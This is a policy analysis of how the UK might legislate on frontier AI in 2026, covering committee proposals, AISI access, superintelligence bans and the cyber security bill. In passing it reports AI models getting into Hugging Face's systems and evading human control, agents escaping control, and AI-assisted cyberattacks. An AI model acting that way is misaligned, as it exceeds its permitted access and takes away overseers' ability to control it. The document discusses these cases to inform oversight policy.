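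A bill containing all ten remedies would be large, and Labour's earlier plan became harder to deliver when ministers tied it to copyright. A short bill on access and incident reporting would leave most of the gaps open, but Parliament could pass it sooner. Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote on 30 November that Burnham had picked up many of its principles that day, though that falls short of a promise to legislate on them.

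### Rules for models or rules for uses?

If an employer uses a small, cheap model to sort job applications and unknowingly rejects most of the older candidates, a law on frontier models would not help those candidates. Rules on recruitment or medical advice, in turn, would not make a frontier model safer if it can break into hospital networks. The human rights committee is mainly concerned with the first kind of danger, and the business committee with the second.

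The human rights committee published its report on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. The report makes 20 recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The committee wants an act that sorts AI by risk, with light requirements for uses such as shopping or planning a party and heavier ones for systems that could seriously harm people's rights. Parliament would write the principles into the act and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to change.

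Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk. This duty is meant to stop large developers from passing their liability on to the hospitals, councils and businesses that use their systems. People would have a right to know when AI plays a significant part in a decision about them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. By that standard, a clerk who approves every recommendation would not be enough.

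Much of this resembles the EU AI Act, which the committee calls a possible "useful point of departure". The committee would go further by requiring companies to get permission before providing or deploying a system that poses a high risk to human rights. Under the EU's rules, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. The committee would also ban using AI to infer people's emotions, which the EU bans only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

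The objection to prior approval is that it could cover a very large number of products. AISI tests a few models a year from a few companies, but a regulator of high-risk uses might have to examine software for thousands of employers, police forces and banks. If the regulator was slow, it would delay useful products as well as harmful ones. The committee does say the law should not place unjustified burdens on businesses, and the number of products needing approval would depend on how narrowly Parliament defined high risk.

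Existing regulators gave the committee mixed support for a new body. Computer Weekly reported that they felt they mainly lacked money and staff rather than legal powers, so much of their enforcement was reactive. One witness, Stephenson, said the government should first fund them properly and help them work together. That would be quicker than founding a new regulator and might solve many of the problems with how AI is used. It would not solve the problem with frontier models, because none of the regulators the article mentions, including Ofcom and the data protection regulator, can approve or refuse a new AI product before release.

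Lord Holmes proposes a lighter cross-sector law. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in 2023, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. In the June debate on Parallel Parliament, he called for principles such as transparency and accountability to have statutory force, for businesses to appoint responsible AI officers, and for labelling to help settle the dispute over creative works. He believes the common law is well suited to this approach because judges can adapt broad principles to new cases.

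A responsible officer might have made the employer in the example check its software. But the bill was not written to give anyone early access to a frontier model, and its requirements would apply to many companies that only use AI. Lord Young's worry about small firms and compliance departments applies most strongly to those requirements. Lord Harper's short act for existing regulators would be even cheaper but would leave frontier developers without a supervisor.

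A broad law also takes longer to agree on. Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the Warnock committee on human embryology, followed by two rounds of government proposals. That process produced lasting rules but took eight years, from the committee's first meeting in 1982 to the resulting act in 1990. Harper warned against still discussing AI legislation in seven years' time. Parliament could pass a narrow law on frontier models first and take longer over the rest.

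In September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government was due to respond to the human rights committee by 14 November. On 17 November, ten organisations wrote to Burnham to complain that no response had appeared. In the letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they also asked for an AI bill with an independent regulator and without exemptions that would weaken people's rights. The government responded to the committee on 20 November. Just over two weeks later, Reynolds publicly rejected compulsory testing.

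### Should AISI test or regulate?

Lord Tarassenko is concerned that AISI has no statute to protect it. He told the Lords in June that a future British government with President Trump's view of AI could close the institute overnight or give it a different job. His bill would have made AISI independent and set out its work in law, including tests before and after release and advice to ministers and Parliament. The bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives private members' bills time for debate.

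Events soon supported part of his argument. He had described AISI as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and within seven weeks Burnham had abolished the department and moved the institute. AISI was not obviously harmed, but the move showed how freely a prime minister can reorganise it. A statute would make this harder, but would not by itself give AISI access to any model, because developers could still refuse.

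Tarassenko would leave the power to ban a model with ministers, who would act on AISI's advice. If necessary, they would use "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend an act of Parliament without passing another one. This would be fast, and he thinks speed will matter if AI begins to design its own successors. He cited Anthropic's prediction that this is more likely than not to happen by 2028. But such powers reduce Parliament's control, and a minister could use them to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

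The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it identifies harm, according to MLex. Conditions are useful because they give a regulator options between full approval and refusal. It could let a company sell a model but require it to keep certain filters on, or to offer the model only to vetted organisations at first, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview. This would go further than the EU, where a company needs no permission to release a model, so regulators cannot attach conditions in advance.

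If AISI became that regulator, the people who find a weakness could also order the company to fix it. But this would revive the worry that companies would tell AISI less. AISI would also have to investigate its own accidents, such as the one during its July tests, and those investigations would not be very convincing.

Britain solves a similar problem in aviation by separating investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Parliament could likewise keep AISI as a laboratory and create a small regulator alongside it. Companies could give AISI information in confidence, and the regulator could penalise them only with evidence it had formally demanded.

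This separation has a drawback. If AISI learned in confidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody would want the regulator to repeat the test before acting. The law would need an exception for serious and urgent dangers, and companies would know that it covered the findings they most wanted to keep private. Separation should still protect the everyday exchanges about filters and test methods, which make up most of the relationship between AISI and the companies.

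### How would the law identify a frontier model?

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of "the most powerful AI models", but a law needs a more exact definition. Training compute is the easiest measure to apply. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and California's SB 53 sets its at 10^26, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 would exceed only the EU's threshold. If Britain copied the EU's figure, companies would at least not have to work out a third definition.

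A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. It would cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a large one that is not. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, and the developer, who usually tests it first, has a reason not to test it too thoroughly.

The two methods work better together. The law could use compute to determine which developers must notify the government and provide access, then use test results to determine which models need stronger safeguards. The business committee's call for definitions of harm and risk thresholds fits the second step. The government would also need the power, which the Commission has, to add models below the compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

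### Before release or before training?

Most of the proposals would let a developer build a model and then restrict its release. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think this would be too late. Lord Watson, one of more than 100 parliamentarians who had joined ControlAI's campaign by June, warned that people could lose control once AI develops further AI on its own. A test before release would not prevent that if it happened inside a company.

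Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills introduced this way seldom pass. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, and that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

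The human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, made a similar recommendation six days later. According to Rijo, the committee would ban developing or providing very powerful systems that could do serious, large-scale damage, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control". The AI Act has no such ban.

That wording shows how hard it would be to write the definition. A strict reader could say that OpenAI's models had already evaded human control when they got into Hugging Face's systems, while a lenient reader could say that people quickly regained control and the harm was limited. Depending on the reading, the ban might cover models in use today or no model yet built. A developer would also have to predict a model's abilities before training it, which is harder than measuring them afterwards.

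A ban on development would have little direct effect in Britain, because none of the three leading Western developers trains its models there, according to Narayan. A ban on deployment would matter more, since it would also apply to foreign systems used in Britain. Parliament could also influence training abroad by setting conditions on how models sold in Britain are trained. The British medicines regulator inspects factories in other countries, and a company that fails an inspection can lose the right to supply British patients. An AI developer might similarly have to show that it had contained its model securely during training. This would be a heavy demand from a medium-sized market, and much more likely to deter companies from selling there than a requirement to report incidents.

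The signatories of the September letter accept that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. They want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and the business committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security in the same year. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers are based. A British ban might help persuade them by showing that one government was willing to go first, but Britain would give up much less than they would.

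## Under what conditions would the UK legislate?

Most of these proposals would need a government bill, or at least a bill the government supports. Since August, ministers have given several different accounts of when they would legislate.

### What ministers said in the autumn

On 3 August, Narayan's condition for legislating was that voluntary testing had stopped protecting the public. By mid-September, a government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Any new measures would rest on evidence and focus on identified risks. This statement was broader than Narayan's because it covered all the laws and regulators that deal with AI, not just the testing of frontier models. But the spokesperson did not say which powers might be missing.

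At the Labour party conference that autumn, Narayan sounded less interested in a law. According to Breese, Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright argument overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim, but it can legally train on material it has licensed. British copyright law also does little to protect the public from models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

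Narayan was firmer in a speech in London on 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to the Cabinet Office. The minister added that the government would not "look to law alone", and most of the measures announced that day were practical. Officials would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, and would plan for emergencies in which AI agents cause serious harm. The only legislation mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

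In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs on the same day, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. The minister also said that the government had worked to "retain access" for AISI to unreleased models. Over several weeks it had talked to developers and American officials, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly. AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

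The government responded to September's loss of access with these talks. Diplomacy was sensible because the White House had caused the problem, but AI companies could also conclude that AISI losing access for several weeks does not make a law more likely.

### Burnham's four principles

On 29 November AISI wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development. The next day he read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. According to the committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), AISI believed that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this, and about whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

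Neither passage calls for a law. But Narayan's position in August depended on the voluntary system continuing to protect the public, and the body that runs the tests was now warning that human control in general might not keep up with AI.

The hearing came three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The department took some services offline as a precaution, but payments continued and there was no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

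Burnham then set out four principles:

- People must stay in control of AI at every level, which means being able to tell when it is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly while working inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

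He wants the G20 countries to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, which Britain will host. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair.

When asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully address the challenges of AI, but the government has set no timetable for other legislation. He also acknowledged that AI might advance so fast that governments would have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

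One good reason to start with other countries is that a developer would gain little by avoiding Britain if the main markets had the same rules. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China or Russia, could delay or weaken the text. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so Britain would still have to write its own law even if a compact succeeded. Labour's 2024 manifesto did not make its promise depend on a compact.

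The journalist Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws". Burnham may still move sooner than he plans. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought the timetable could "shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

Some developers might welcome a binding law. Burnham told the committee he had gathered from people at the leading labs that "intervention is needed", according to Byrne's copy of the transcript. OpenAI has publicly supported binding British rules for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, Business Quarter reported in September. Developers who support rules in general may still oppose a particular bill, but their support is a reason to doubt that every developer would resist a British law.

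### MI6 and the Business Secretary

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she told the Doha Forum (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She also wanted crisis hotlines with China, and warned that AI might make it easier to obtain chemical and biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure.

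Metreweli complained that AISI's funding is only 0.004% of what the world spends on AI, or £80m a year compared with more than £2 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that spending goes on chips and data centres, and the cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to the cost of the computers that run it. Still, £80m is not much for a body that is supposed to keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

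The next day Reynolds rejected compulsory testing. Metreweli had appealed to developers and Reynolds was opposing a law, so they did not strictly contradict each other. But according to Business Quarter, Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement of AI development, and compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, which are compulsory. An appeal seems unlikely to produce anything similar, especially among Chinese developers that have no agreement with AISI. At the very least, the government had not settled on one message.

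### What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill do?

Ministers often mention the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill when MPs ask about AI. The bill updates the 2018 security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, requires those covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and increases the fines for poor security.

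Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network and shuts down its booking system. Under the bill, the hospital, or the company that runs its IT, might have to report the attack within a day and show that its defences were adequate. The developer would not have to report anything just because it had made the model, nor would it have to test the model, show it to AISI or delay its release. If the model ran in a British data centre, the operator would have to protect the building and its computers, but would not have to supervise the behaviour of every customer's model.

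The bill could therefore make attacks by frontier models less damaging, but it was not designed to make the models safer. It is also not clear that the bill would have helped the Department for Work and Pensions. After the attack on the department, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

Other amendments could bring the bill closer to frontier AI. In October the government was considering how organisations should report near misses and how investigators could learn from AI incidents, including cases where an agent escapes human control. It planned to discuss the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would assess these ideas against the evidence from its own inquiry.

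The most far-reaching idea is the clause Smith reported in October, which would allow inspections of foreign AI companies and tests of their platforms. If Parliament passed it in that form, Britain would have much of the statutory access that AISI lacks, without a separate AI bill. But the Prime Minister's Office did not mention such a clause on 30 November, and Reynolds's remarks a week later make it doubtful that the government would use it for routine tests.

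Parliament has had the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill since November 2025. Narayan gave evidence to the Public Bill Committee on 3 February 2026 (*Examination of Witness*, 2026). In June MPs were still debating new clauses, including one on the risks of foreign state ownership (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By October the bill had reached the Lords, and at the end of November the government was still promising to pass it.

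### Does the threat of a law influence companies?

The threat of a stricter law can work even if the law is never passed, because developers who believe that refusing to cooperate would lead to one have a reason to cooperate voluntarily. The threat works only if developers know roughly what would trigger the law and expect the government to notice a breach, and if the law could follow soon enough to matter.

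A rough calculation shows why all three are important. Suppose a law would cost a developer £100m. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that ministers would notice a breach, a 20% chance that they would then decide to legislate, and a 50% chance that the law would arrive in time to affect its plans:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × £100m = £5m

These figures are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, a single low one weakens the whole threat. Here, the developer would not accept a delay that cost it £10m. If ministers were certain to notice the breach and 80% likely to act on it, the expected cost would rise to £40m, and the developer would be better off accepting the delay.

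A company may have reasons to cooperate other than the threat of a law, such as its reputation or the value of AISI's advice. It may hope that its rivals will behave well enough to prevent legislation, since a law would apply to every company. The threat has little effect on a company that already wants binding rules.

Research on pollution suggests that such threats can work. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found in 2000 that American companies reduced their toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry that then had no real penalties, and found in the same year that its members improved more slowly than companies outside it. Short and Toffel found in 2010 that companies were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves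 when inspectors watched them closely, but less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of penalties.

American law made large factories publish their toxic emissions, which let researchers and campaigners compare companies. Nobody publishes similar figures on how frontier AI developers treat AISI.

Britain has threatened to legislate before. In 2011 a government-commissioned review asked the largest listed companies to raise the share of women on their boards from 12.5% to 25% by 2015, with quotas as a possible alternative. The share reached 26% without quotas. It helped that the target was clear and anyone could count the directors, although changing attitudes probably helped too.

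The press was a less successful case. In 1990 an official committee chaired by the lawyer David Calcutt gave newspapers 18 months to show that they could regulate themselves. Calcutt concluded in 1993 that they had failed and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government decided not to create one. Even a clear trigger for legislation, with a deadline and a public verdict, has little effect if ministers don't want to act on it.

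#### Do companies know the trigger?

Developers cannot know what would trigger a law, because ministers have given different answers. In August the stated condition was that voluntary testing had failed, and in October it was that a law was necessary. In November Burnham put international agreement first. Reynolds opposed a law on compulsory testing and named no circumstances in which he would accept one.

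A company could reasonably conclude that a frontier AI bill is unlikely before the Manchester summit unless something goes badly wrong, but it would not know what would count. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions led to reviews of cyber defences rather than a frontier AI bill. Burnham did not say which AI tools the attackers had used, so rules on frontier developers might not have prevented the attack.

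#### Would anyone notice a breach?

Ministers can learn of some breaches that are hidden from the public. If a developer refused to provide a model, AISI would know at once and could tell ministers, who could then warn the developer privately. But pressure to legislate is more likely to come from Parliament, and MPs often do not know which models AISI has received.

The government also finds it harder to see what happens inside a company. Byrne pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of AI, though Anthropic had at least given the evaluator access. Burnham's second and third principles, on reporting incidents and independent checks, would make breaches easier to notice, but they are still only proposals. The government is threatening to legislate partly to get the information it would need to decide when to do so.

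#### Could a law arrive in time?

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a discouraging example because almost six years passed between the government's proposals and the first main duties on platforms. The government published the proposals in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022. The bill became law in October 2023, and the first main duties applied in March 2025.

If ministers introduced a frontier AI bill straight after the Manchester summit in November 2027, and it moved at the same speed, it would become law in June 2029 and its duties would start in November 2030. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a different government might implement the law or repeal it. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about five months in 2026.

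A frontier AI bill could pass much faster than the Online Safety Act, which was very long and went through Parliament under three prime ministers. A short bill on access and incident reports would raise fewer questions, and many government bills pass within a year. Parliament can act even faster in an emergency. On 12 April 2025, it passed a law in a single day to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running.

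The steel law was short, and the furnaces were in Britain. An emergency AI law might order companies to switch off a dangerous closed model for British customers, but it could not create a team of inspectors overnight. Rules written in a day would also be more likely to contain mistakes. Publishing a draft bill would make the threat to legislate more credible, because MPs could correct it in advance and companies would know what to expect. Ministers may have some material for a draft, since Starmer's government explored compulsory tests before he left office.

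### The case for a vague trigger

A vague trigger has advantages. A company could comply with the wording of a precise trigger and still defeat its purpose, for instance by delivering a model the night before release. A precise list would also leave out unforeseen dangers, which is a serious problem when the technology changes this fast.

An automatic trigger could also force ministers to act at the wrong moment. If they had promised to legislate after any four-week loss of access, the White House could, by blocking access, have triggered a British law against companies that were willing to cooperate. Ministers would then have had to break their promise or pass a law that did not solve the problem, and either choice would have made their next threat less credible.

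Maintaining good relations with companies is another reason not to set an explicit trigger for legislation. Short and Toffel's finding suggests that companies may keep promises less reliably when they make them under threat. An explicit trigger could also make companies more guarded with AISI. A cautious company may also cooperate more if it doesn't know exactly how much it can do before the government legislates.

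This last argument only works if companies believe there is some point at which the government would act. After two years of postponed plans and a refusal from the Business Secretary, they have good reason to doubt it. The government could address this doubt without an automatic trigger by publishing a record of AISI's access to each model and setting a date for telling Parliament whether the voluntary system was still good enough. Ministers would keep their discretion but would have to explain how they used it.

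### What could lead to a law?

A serious incident in Britain is the most obvious event that could lead the UK to legislate, particularly if investigators traced it to a frontier model that its developer had not submitted to AISI for testing. The government would then find it hard to argue that voluntary testing was enough. An accident with an open-weight model would cause as much alarm, but a British law might not have prevented it.

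A developer's own refusal to work with AISI would also be a stronger reason to legislate than September's interruption, because a British law could address the refusal directly. One refusal might lead only to private pressure. If several companies refused, or one refused for a long time, the agreements would no longer give Britain the access on which ministers base their case against a law.

US decisions may matter more than either. If the United States required testing before release, developers would have to prepare for it anyway, and Britain could ask for similar access with less fear of losing products or provoking a trade dispute. A strong Manchester Compact would have much the same effect, but on Burnham's timetable it is almost a year away.

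Before then, new legal powers are most likely to come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because it is already in the Lords and ministers have said they are considering changes to it. Duties to report AI incidents would be the most suitable addition. They would support Burnham's second principle without delaying the release of any model, so Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing would hardly apply.
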